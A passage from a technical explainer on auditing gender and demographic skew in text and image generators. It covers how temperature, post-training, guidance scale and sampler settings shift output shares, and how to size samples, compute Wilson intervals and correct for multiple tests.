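| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 3.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 | 3.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 | 1.72 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.01 |

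A higher temperature makes the sampler draw more minority tokens, but the default rule still discards them, and its slope never comes near 1. Without peeking, the slope passes through 1 somewhere between *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1, but the text is already deteriorating by then. At *T* = 1, 87% of these English stories contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Drawing the protagonist's pronoun first, from the probabilities on the blank canvas, and then letting the default sampler write the rest around it kept the slope between 1.02 and 1.04 at every temperature.

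Unlike LLaDA and Dream, which are small open models, most chatbots generate one token after another. They keep every token they draw, so peeking can't arise, and at *T* = 1 without truncation their outputs follow their probabilities exactly.

### How little variety post-training leaves

Raising the temperature can only spread outputs over options that still have some probability. Developers train a base model to continue text from a very large collection, then post-train it on instructions and preferred answers to make an assistant. Several papers from 2026 suggest that post-training removes much of the variety that a higher temperature could otherwise bring out.

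The most direct evidence comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o 200 times at *T* = 1 to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected which answer it gave but did not make its answers vary. A request for a random whole number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of calls.

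The token probabilities show why a higher temperature would not have helped. With the 70/30 instruction in place, the scores of A and B differed by 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Producing a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's API allows at most 2, and at that setting A would still come up about 1,600 times for every B.

Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions on five such targets. Their measure is the fraction of answers that would have to change to match the target, so 0 is a perfect match:

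| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

OLMo-2, another model family, has a public checkpoint from after each stage of training, and the error rose at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.442 for the finished assistant. Training Qwen's base model further on material other than instructions, mostly code, didn't raise the error (0.203 before, 0.168 after).

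The base models in the table saw three worked examples in their prompts and the assistants saw none, which could in principle explain some of the gap. To control for this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added the post-training changes to Qwen's weights a quarter at a time. The error rose steadily from 0.198 to 0.459.

The same assistants could still describe the distribution that their repeated outputs failed to match. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the probabilities in a single answer, its error averaged 0.03, compared with 0.52 for repeated sampling. An auditor therefore can't measure a chatbot's output by asking it what share of its engineers would be women, because the reply may describe the workforce well but not what the chatbot writes.

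These tests use artificial target percentages, whereas a user who asks for a story about an engineer specifies none. The collapse also varies widely between models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, appeared 11% of the time.

Stories give a less artificial test. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected human stories from a Reddit writing forum and had ten models write from the same prompts. An automatic judge then chose which of two candidate stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. When one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the judge picked it at least 62.6% of the time for every model, and 80% to 90% of the time for most. With human references and human candidates, the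 figure was 30.8%.

Thennal D K and Hatzel varied the temperature only for three versions of a small model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of post-training. For the version trained only on example answers, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the same-model figure from 99.2% to 76.9%. Temperature made little difference for the two versions that also had preference training, and top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three. The judge in this test agreed with human annotators only 77% of the time, and it compared plots, not the characters' demographics. Still, the formula predicts this pattern if preference training has already pushed the leading options close to certainty.

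Simulated survey answers show the same pattern. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, prompted a small model, Phi-3, to answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of some group, such as Germans or women, and sampled 500 answers to each question. Between *T* = 0.6 and *T* = 1.0, the average variance of the answers rose only from 0.068 to 0.078, still below the variance among real respondents, and invalid answers became more common. A version of Phi-3 with extra training on Reddit posts by members of each group had a variance of 0.104 at the lowest temperature, so the extra training increased variance more than raising the temperature across the whole range did.

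Extra training doesn't always widen the range of a model's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire, then measured how much of the range of human answers the personas covered. Llama-3.1-8B covered 47%, while a version further trained on characters from literature covered 16%. Adding more personas did little to close the gap with humans for any of the models.

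Changing the prompt can recover variety that raising the temperature doesn't. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion questions in the role of 100 different people. When they repeated the same persona and question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. On 13 of the questions, the distance between the model's answers and real survey results fell from 0.479 to 0.463 when they raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, and from 0.481 to 0.374 when they kept *T* = 1 but varied the wording of the question and the order of the options. This is another reason for an audit of neutral prompts to run several wordings, and to keep their results separate from those of a temperature test.

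### Choosing the settings

Researchers have been advised to report decoding settings since at least *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The study prompted GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are tiny by current standards, with openings that named a group, such as "The woman worked as". Raising the temperature increased the share of GPT-2's texts that portrayed the person negatively from 15.6% to 28.1% for women and from 26.6% to 32.9% for men, so the gap narrowed because the texts about women worsened more. Changing top-p could reverse which of two religious groups was portrayed more favorably. Because the prompts specified the group, these results concern how people are portrayed, not who appears.

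The right settings for an audit of who appears in a model's outputs depend on what the auditor wants to know. To measure what users get, the auditor should keep the deployment defaults. With an API, that means leaving temperature and truncation unset, unless the audit concerns a product whose developer has chosen other values, in which case the auditor should use those. A story generator run at *T* = 0.5 has a different output distribution from the same model run at *T* = 1.

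To measure the model itself, the auditor should set *T* = 1, top-p to 1 and top-k off, so that the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Some services fix or hide these values, and an audit of those can only describe the service, not the underlying model. For a diffusion language model, the auditor also has to avoid a peeking rule and fill one token per step. Che and colleagues recommend that every fairness evaluation of such models report the rule, the order, the number of tokens per step and the temperature.

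Testing a model at several temperatures separates the model's own skew from the skew added by the temperature setting. Suppose an app running at *T* = 0.5 gives 97% male engineers, and the same model at *T* = 1 gives 85%, as the one-token formula predicts. Relative to equal shares, the app's skew is 47 percentage points. The model accounts for 35 of them and the temperature for the other 12, which the developer could remove by raising *T* to 1, without retraining the model. If the share is still 97% at *T* = 1, that change would not reduce the skew.

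The sweep should use the same prompts at every temperature and report the shares for each prompt, since pooled shares can stay the same while the outputs for individual prompts collapse to one group. The auditor should also count the unreadable and unclassifiable outputs at each temperature. They become more common as the temperature rises, and if they are more frequent in stories about one gender, dropping them will shift the gender shares among the rest.

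## Guidance scale and sampler settings in image models

The guidance scale in a diffusion image model controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. It is the nearest equivalent to a temperature setting, which these models usually lack. A higher scale makes pictures fit the prompt more closely and vary less, and it can increase a moderate majority of men or women to nearly 100% of the people shown.

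### How noise becomes a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise of known, varying strength to many captioned pictures and having a neural network predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise and the software removes part of it. The result then goes back into the network for the next step, and generation usually takes 20 to 50 steps.

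Pictures made this way often match the prompt only loosely, so most systems add classifier-free guidance. At every step the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the software combines them:

guided prediction = unprompted prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

When the guidance scale *w* is 0, the prompt has no effect. At 1, the unprompted predictions cancel out, leaving the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, the software exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Default scales are usually well above 1. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for the version of FLUX.2 tested.

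*Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) numbers the scale differently. In that paper, 0 means ordinary prompted sampling and −1 means no prompt, so its values are one lower for the same setting. An auditor comparing two studies has to check which convention each uses.

### A toy case

An idealised formula describes what guidance is meant to do:

*p_w*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w*

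Here *x* is a picture, *y* is the prompt, *p*(*x*) is the picture's probability when the prompt is empty, and *p*(*y* | *x*) measures how well the prompt fits the picture. Guidance raises that fit to the power *w*, so a small advantage in fit becomes a large one.

Suppose half the people in a model's unprompted pictures are women, and 70% of the engineers it draws without guidance (*w* = 1) are men. Because the unprompted split is even, pictures of men must fit "engineer" 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, times as well as pictures of women. At *w* = 4, the odds that an engineer is a man are 2.33 to the fourth power, or about 29.6 to 1, so 97% of the engineers are men.

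| Guidance scale | Share of men among engineers |
|---|---|
| 0 (prompt ignored) | 50% |
| 1 (no guidance) | 70% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% |

In this case a scale of 4 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.25 on a choice between two words. The two settings differ when the unprompted pictures aren't balanced. Lowering the temperature favours whichever option leads, while guidance favours whichever group the prompt makes more common than it is without a prompt:

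odds at scale *w* = unprompted odds × (unguided odds / unprompted odds)^*w*

The toy case assumes that fit to the prompt doesn't vary among pictures of men or among pictures of women. Real pictures do vary, and raising the fit to a power gives most of the weight to those that fit best. Suppose every picture of a man has a fit of 7, while 30% of the pictures of women have a fit of 10 and the rest have a fit of 0. The average fit for women is 3, so the unguided share of men is still 70%. At *w* = 4, the weight is 7⁴ = 2,401 for men and 0.3 × 10⁴ = 3,000 for women, so the share of men falls to 44%.

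The calculation also assumes that the network has learned both distributions accurately and that the sampler draws from the formula's distribution. The second assumption is false in general, as *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves for a simple setting. The software applies the formula separately at each noise level, and the resulting targets don't form one process that ends at the formula's distribution. In a simulated example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), strong guidance made the samples cluster too tightly and moved some into regions where the original distribution has little probability.

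Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out that when the images for a prompt form several clusters, guided sampling exaggerates each cluster's distinctive features and concentrates the results around the image that a starting noise of zero would give. They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose results split almost evenly between two options without guidance, such as a subject facing left or right. With the same 512 starting noises at each guidance scale, the option in the zero-noise image became more common as the scale rose, but the other never disappeared. These splits weren't demographic, but they suggest that guidance can unbalance an even split and may not carry a skew all the way to 100%. The theory helps explain why each option's share changes, but auditors have to measure the size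 of the change.

### How much the scale matters in practice

Kim and colleagues measured this for 33 occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]". They used five guidance scales per model, from 2.5 to 12.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 1.5 to 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 3, and 1 to 5 on FLUX.2. They generated 100 pictures with each of three random seeds for every occupation and scale, a total of 49,500 per model. An automatic classifier labelled the pictures by perceived gender.

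They split total bias into two parts. Model bias is the gap between the target share and the share at a chosen reference scale. Guidance bias is the change in share from the reference scale to the scale in use. In the toy case, with equal shares as the target and *w* = 1 as the reference, the engineers have a model bias of 20 percentage points towards men. Moving to *w* = 4 adds a guidance bias of 27 points, for a total of 47. The split depends on the reference scale, so an auditor has to state it. The two parts can have opposite signs, and for some occupations, raising the scale moved the share of women closer to half.

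On FLUX.2, the gap between the highest and lowest shares of women across the five guidance scales averaged 15.9 points per occupation. StayFair, the method Kim and colleagues propose, reduced this gap to 8.4 points with little change in image quality. It replaces the empty prompt with one shifted towards "male" or "female", and for each occupation it searches for the shift that makes the share of women roughly equal at the lowest and highest scales.

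Most of the skew remained because StayFair addresses only the part that guidance adds. At each occupation's worst guidance scale, the share of women in FLUX.2 images differed from 50% by an average of 44.3 points with ordinary guidance and 36.0 points (a split of 86 to 14) with StayFair.

Chance also accounts for part of any measured range. If the true share of women were 10% at all five guidance scales, and each scale had 100 independent images, the highest and lowest measured shares would differ by about 7 points on average. Using the same starting noises at every scale reduces this difference, but part of the remaining 8.4 points is probably due to chance.

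The models' ranges aren't directly comparable because the tested scales start at different points. In the toy case, the share of men rises by 14 points between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2, but by only 4 between *w* = 3 and *w* = 4. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small model trained on coloured digits, where about two thirds of the shift came between the two lowest scales. Their tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 began at a scale of 2.5, so they would have missed any similar shift below that.

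### Debiased models drift too

Developers who train a model to produce more balanced groups usually do so at a single guidance scale. Kim and colleagues took two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been balanced at a scale of 7.5, one by fine-tuning and one by editing the layers that connect the text to the picture, and ran them at scales from 2.5 to 12.5. They also tried extending the balancing to the whole range. The table shows the average range in the share of women, in percentage points:

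| Approach | Fine-tuned version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced at 7.5, ordinary guidance | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Balanced at randomly varied scales | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| Separate model balanced for each scale | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| Balanced at 7.5, with StayFair | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Separate models did badly because each had its own remaining bias, so the share could jump when the user moved from one scale to the next.

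An average over guidance scales can hide this drift. For the fine-tuned version with ordinary guidance, the average distance from equal shares was nearly the same at a scale of 7.5 (13.7 points) as over all five scales (14.1 points), even though the share of women within an occupation moved by an average of 19.3 points.

### Why guidance amplifies male majorities more

Kim and colleagues also compared outputs at low and high guidance scales with US workforce statistics for 25 occupations, using four phrasings of each. They counted a pair of occupation and phrasing as amplified if the higher scale increased the share of the gender that holds most jobs in that occupation. This does not measure whether the model amplifies its training data, which needs a different reference. On FLUX.2, the higher scale amplified 96.2% of male-majority pairs (50 of 52) but only 39.6% of female-majority pairs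 (19 of 48). On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

They attribute this to both models leaning towards women when there is no prompt. They plotted each pair's share of women at the high scale against its share at the low scale. On the fitted curve, the two shares were equal at 63% women on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. Pairs that started above that point tended to gain women, and pairs below it tended to lose them. In the idealised formula, the point of no change equals the unprompted share.

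It may seem odd that a lean towards women produces more men. Guidance moves each picture away from the unprompted prediction, so if that prediction leans female, the push is towards men. Putting 63% women into the toy formula at *w* = 4 gives these results:

| Occupation without guidance | Occupation at *w* = 4 |
|---|---|
| 70% men | 99% men |
| 70% women | 86% women |
| 55% women | 31% women |

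The occupation in the last row shifts from a female majority to a male one because its initial share of women, 55%, is below the unprompted share of 63%.

To test the explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the empty prompt towards "male". The point of no change moved to 50% on FLUX.2 and 52% on Stable Diffusion 3. The difference in amplification strength between the two sides of that point fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. The unprompted lean therefore seems to account for nearly all of the asymmetry in Stable Diffusion 3 and less than half in FLUX.2.

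The 39.6% figure may also partly reflect how the pairs were sorted. Photographers (50.7% women) and professors (52.3%) count as female-majority occupations. If a model already draws mostly men for one of these occupations and guidance adds more, the model's own skew increases, but the pair counts as one that guidance did not amplify.

Guidance does not favour men in every model. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women that guidance left unchanged was below 50%, which suggests that the model leans towards men without a prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3, with four perceived-race groups, raising the guidance scale increased the largest group's share for some occupations and reduced it for others. For photographers, the shares of two groups rose. An auditor therefore can't assume that a higher scale always enlarges the largest group.

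### Samplers, step counts and faster models

The sampler is the procedure that determines how much noise to remove at each step and whether to add fresh noise. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) showed in *How I Met Your Bias* that the sampler can change demographic shares while the trained model stays the same. Using a sampler that added no fresh noise, they prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps.

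The share of women fell by 3.8 points, from 5.1% to 1.3%, a drop of about three quarters. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop, since each setting had at least 673 usable pictures. An image quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so two settings can produce equally good pictures with different demographics.

The cause is less clear. Roos and colleagues suggest that taking only a few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some pictures towards rarer results. In their small models of coloured digits, however, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, whereas for the pictures of lawyers it mattered even without added noise.

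Companies also replace slow models with versions trained to work in a few steps, often with the effect of guidance built into the weights. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 such replacements with their slower originals, using prompts that named an object but not its colour. After a correction for sampling noise, the difference in colour distribution between each replacement and its original ranged from 0.054 to 0.303, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Two replacements made fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX did the reverse. Changes in standard quality scores explained at most about 5% of the variation between objects.

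*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that demographics change as well. It scores how closely the sex, race and age of generated people match population and workforce statistics, with 100 as a perfect match. The original Stable Diffusion XL scored 89.3, and three faster versions all scored slightly lower, between 85.8 and 87.8. An audit of the original model therefore can't replace an audit of a faster version.

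### When a service hides its settings

Many commercial services don't disclose the guidance scale or sampler, and some don't say what kind of model they use. An auditor can still count repeated outputs. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) does this for objects, using 20 pictures per prompt from open models and from closed services such as GPT Image-1 and Imagen 4. Such counts can't separate bias caused by guidance from bias in the model itself.

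The auditor can vary the settings the service offers, such as a quality level, a fast mode or a style option, and report each as a separate condition. The auditor may be unable to identify the cause of any difference, because one option can change the model, the number of steps and the rewritten prompt at the same time.

Some image generators produce images token by token, as language models produce text, rather than by diffusion. Temperature and truncation affect their outputs, and guidance may too, since developers also use it outside diffusion, as Pfrommer and colleagues note. An auditor who can run such a model should test all three settings.

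### Testing a range of settings

As with text models, an audit of what users get should begin with the default settings. If users can change the guidance scale, the auditor should also test several values across the range they are likely to choose, plus *w* = 1 if the pictures are still good enough to label. Adding low values is more useful than adding high ones because much of the shift can happen at the low end. The auditor should keep the sampler and number of steps fixed during this test and vary them in a separate one.

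Each setting should use the same seeds, so that a change in the demographic shares reflects the setting and not different starting noise. Suppose 300 seeds give 70% men at one scale and 80% at another. With separate seeds, the standard error of that 10-point difference is about 3.5 points. With shared seeds, if 12% of the pictures change from a woman to a man and 2% change the other way, the standard error is about 2.1 points. Matching that precision with separate seeds would take nearly three times as many pictures. If the sampler adds fresh noise, that noise has to be the same as well. If a service doesn't accept seeds, the auditor needs more pictures to reach the same precision.

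The results should include the share for each prompt at each setting, the average distance from the reference, and the largest distance along with the setting that produced it. For example, if the share of men at five guidance scales is 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the average share is 50%. Measured against a reference of 50%, the average distance is 12 points and the largest is 20. The range is 40 points.

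Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, base their verdicts on the worst case. They scored how masculine each picture looked from 0 to 1, and took the largest distance between the average score and 0.5 at any tested scale. A prompt passes if the whole interval around that distance is at most 0.10, fails if the whole interval is above 0.10, and is otherwise inconclusive. (The interval has to allow for having picked the worst of several scales.) Their intervals for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

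| Prompt | Ordinary guidance | With StayFair | Verdict for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | 0.162 to 0.263 | Fails |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | 0.338 to 0.439 | Fails |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

These figures come from a small model that predicts the image generator's scores in about a twentieth of the time per sample. The intervals cover sampling error but not errors in the predictions. For the scientist prompt, the predicted and real scores differed by an average of up to 0.093, nearly the whole tolerance. Building and checking the predictor took 1,000 full runs of the image generator at each of six guidance scales for every prompt. An auditor who needs only 300 pictures at each of five scales would do less work by generating them directly.

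## How many outputs to generate

If an auditor asks for an engineer 100 times and gets 70 men, another 100 requests might easily give 64 or 75. The number of outputs to generate depends on how much error the auditor can accept and on whether the conclusion is about one prompt, one role or occupations in general.

### Sampling error

Treat each output as a draw that shows a man with probability *p*. If the draws are independent, the share of men among *n* outputs has a standard error of

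√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share and the true one. About 95% of repeated audits would land within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, a distance known as the 95% margin. It is widest when *p* is 50%:

| Outputs | 95% margin at *p* = 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 385 | ±5 points |
| 1,068 | ±3 points |
| 9,604 | ±1 point |

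Halving the margin of error takes four times as many outputs, because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*. The margin depends on the number of outputs used to calculate each reported share, which can be far smaller than a study's total. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* used 8,000 pictures, but only 20 for each of its 400 combinations of model, object and prompt.

The auditor also has to allow for unusable outputs. Girrbach and colleagues kept 71% of their 3.2 million pictures. They removed pictures with no person, no recognisable gender or both men and women, and dropped a prompt entirely if fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures remained. At that rate, an auditor who wants 385 usable pictures would need to generate about 540.

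### Shares near 0% or 100%

The textbook confidence interval, the observed share plus or minus a margin of error, is unreliable when nearly all the outputs show one group. For 97 men in 100 pictures, it runs from 93.7% to an impossible 100.3%. For 100 men in 100 pictures, it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never draws a woman.

The textbook 95% interval can also contain the true value less than 95% of the time in other cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true values. With 100 observations, the interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A larger sample doesn't always help. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true share is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 observations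 but only 79.2% of the time with 592.

The Wilson interval avoids most of this by working backwards. It includes every possible true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, using the standard error that the possible true share would produce. If *p̂* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96, its ends are

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

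For 97 men in 100, the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 99.0%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities and runs from 91.5% to 99.4%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. Roos and colleagues chose it for their pictures of lawyers, while Bowyer and colleagues and Brown and colleagues both prefer Wilson. For heavily skewed prompts, the choice between these two intervals matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula.

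### What zero means

If the true share of women is *q*, ten pictures contain no women with probability (1 − *q*)^10. That probability is 5% when *q* is 26%, so finding no women in ten pictures is compatible with a true share of up to 26% (a one-sided 95% limit). With no women in 20 pictures the limit is 14%, and with none in 100 it is 3%. When a sample of more than about 30 pictures contains no women, the limit is very nearly 3 divided by the number of pictures.

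This affects many published results. Using ordinary prompts and ten pictures for each pair of model and occupation, Raza and colleagues reported either 0% or 100% women in 15 of 25 pairs. Four of the five models produced no female software engineers. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that 22% of US computer programmers are women. If that is the right comparison, a model that matched it exactly would still produce ten men in a row 8% of the time, so none of the four results is strong evidence of skew by itself. But four such models would all produce only men about once in 21,000 attempts. At least one of the four almost certainly produces too few women, but ten pictures from each aren't enough to show which.

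### Outputs that come in groups

Pictures made from the same wording or the same seed tend to resemble one another. As with batches, the auditor divides the number of outputs by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is now the number of outputs that share a wording or a seed and *ρ* is their correlation.

If an auditor generates 100 pictures of engineers, 20 from each of five wordings, and pictures from the same wording have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 100 pictures then carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the margin of error for an estimate of 50% grows from 10 percentage points to 17. However many pictures the auditor generates from these five wordings, the full set will never carry more information than 50 independent pictures (5 divided by 0.1).

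This correction applies to claims about how a model draws engineers under any reasonable wording. If the claim covers only the average of those five wordings, the ordinary formula is fine, or even slightly cautious, because the auditor has tested all of them.

Reusing seeds can create a second kind of grouping. Gupta and Brown, who compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, used the same 20 seeds for every model, occupation and wording. The 100 pictures for each pair of model and occupation therefore start from only 20 different noise patterns. If the noise completely determined gender, those 100 pictures would give no more information about gender than 20 independent ones. The reported margins, ±9.8 points for each pair and ±1.8 for each model's 2,000 pictures, are calculated as if every picture were independent. Reusing seeds is useful for comparing two settings, as with guidance scales,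 but fresh seeds for each wording give a better estimate of a single share.

An auditor can also estimate the effect of grouping from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similarities between results in the same group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The method needs many groups, though. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also too narrow in small samples, so an auditor with five wordings should show all five results rather than rely on a single corrected margin.

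### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an auditor can afford *N* outputs and wants the average share of men across occupations in general. They pick *k* occupations at random and generate *N*/*k* outputs for each. Let *B* be the variance of the true shares between occupations, and *W* the average variance of a single output within an occupation. The variance of the estimated average is then

*B*/*k* + *W*/*N*

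The budget fixes the second term, so the only way to reduce the error is to test more occupations. For example, suppose the true shares of men average 75% and have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 2,000 outputs, the approximate margins are:

| Occupations × outputs each | Margin for occupations in general | Margin for one occupation at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 100 | ±11 points | ±10 points |
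| 100 × 20 | ±5 points | ±22 points |
| 200 × 10 | ±4 points | ±31 points |

An auditor studying nurses should generate only pictures of nurses, using many prompt wordings. If pictures from the same wording have a correlation of 0.1, 100 pictures from 20 wordings give as much information as 71 independent pictures, compared with 34 if they come from five wordings.

Miller uses the same split of the variance to decide how often to repeat each question in a benchmark. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100%, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds. He also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because in a similar example greedy decoding triples the variance between questions. (Reading the probabilities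 directly, where possible, removes the within-question noise without that problem.)

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in image generators, recommends at least three seeds. Scores from two single seeds correlated at only 0.62, while the average of three seeds had a reliability of 0.83. Three seeds may be enough to compare scores across a large benchmark, but in three pictures of an engineer, a demographic group's share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

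Most auditors want both an overall figure and results for particular prompts, so they have to compromise between using more prompts and generating more outputs for each. Girrbach and colleagues generated 40 images for each of five wordings of every prompt. They note that earlier studies typically used fewer than 200 prompts and no more than 20 images per prompt.

### Noise that looks like sensitivity to wording

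When an auditor tries several wordings of a prompt with a few outputs each, each group's share of the outputs will differ between wordings by chance, even if the wording has no effect. With 20 pictures per wording and a true share of 77% men, the standard deviation of this chance variation is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 20), or about 9 percentage points.

Gupta and Brown's prompt sensitivity index is this kind of standard deviation. For each occupation, they generated 20 pictures under each of five wordings and calculated how much the share of men varied between wordings. The index averaged 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 for versions 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 for version 3 Medium. They conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 77% men overall, and at that share, chance variation between sets of 20 pictures seems to account for almost all of its 9.6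 points.

That comparison somewhat overstates the noise expected from chance, because 77% is an average over very different occupations. Chance produces a spread of about 11 points when the true share is 50% but only 3 when it is 98%, and many of the occupations were close to 100% men. A better estimate treats the historically male and female occupations separately. Stable Diffusion XL drew about 96% men for the historically male occupations and 66% for the historically female ones, so the average noise is no more than about 7.4 points. For version 3 Medium, the shares were 95% and 45%, and the limit is about 8.0 points. Reusing the seeds probably lowers the noise further, since all five wordings shared the same random starting points.

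Because variances add, the noise has to be removed by subtracting squares. This leaves √(12.0² − 7.4²), or about 9 points, for Stable Diffusion XL and about 11 for version 3 Medium. These rough figures suggest that wording does matter in both models, but by less than the published index implies. The evidence that wording's effect has grown is weaker. Version 3 Medium's results for historically female occupations are closer to 50%, where chance differences are largest, so its index would rise somewhat even if wording had no more effect than before. None of the study's ten significance tests covers the index.

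An auditor can measure the noise floor by shuffling the wording labels among an occupation's pictures, recalculating the index and repeating this a thousand times. If the wordings share seeds, the shuffling should stay within each seed. If the model is really sensitive to wording, the original index should be well above the shuffled ones. Larger samples reduce the noise, and at a true share of 77%, about 200 pictures per wording bring it down to 3 points. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used 400 per phrase, which keeps the noise to at most 2.5 points, far too little to explain the gaps it found between phrases.

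Text models have the same problem. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times per model. The choice of prompt explained 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and differences between repeated runs of the same prompt explained 34%. Their figures imply that, with one run per prompt on a single model, about 69% of the variance between prompts would be due to chance. For the originality of the ideas, the share would be about 18%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on what the auditor measures.

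*Brittlebench* (2026) tests language models on reworded questions. It runs each wording only once, so it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation between runs separately from the effect of wording, using ten seeds for one fixed wording and 30 wordings at temperature 0. Temperature 0 would be a poor choice for measuring demographics, because greedy decoding can turn a tiny difference between wordings into a complete switch of gender in the outputs.

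### Testing many occupations at once

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm about once in 20 tries. If an auditor tests 80 perfectly balanced prompts, about four will look skewed, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%.

Two standard corrections deal with this differently. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports as skewed. To apply Benjamini–Hochberg to *M* tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with a threshold of 0.05 × *i*/*M*. They find the last p-value at or below its threshold, then report that result and every one before it.

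Suppose five of ten occupations have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the other five are above 0.1. Without correction, five occupations look skewed at the 0.05 level. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because 0.019 is below its threshold of 0.020 but 0.030 is above its threshold of 0.025. Holm keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening exercise in which each result will be followed up with more outputs, while Holm is safer if each occupation will be reported as a finding.

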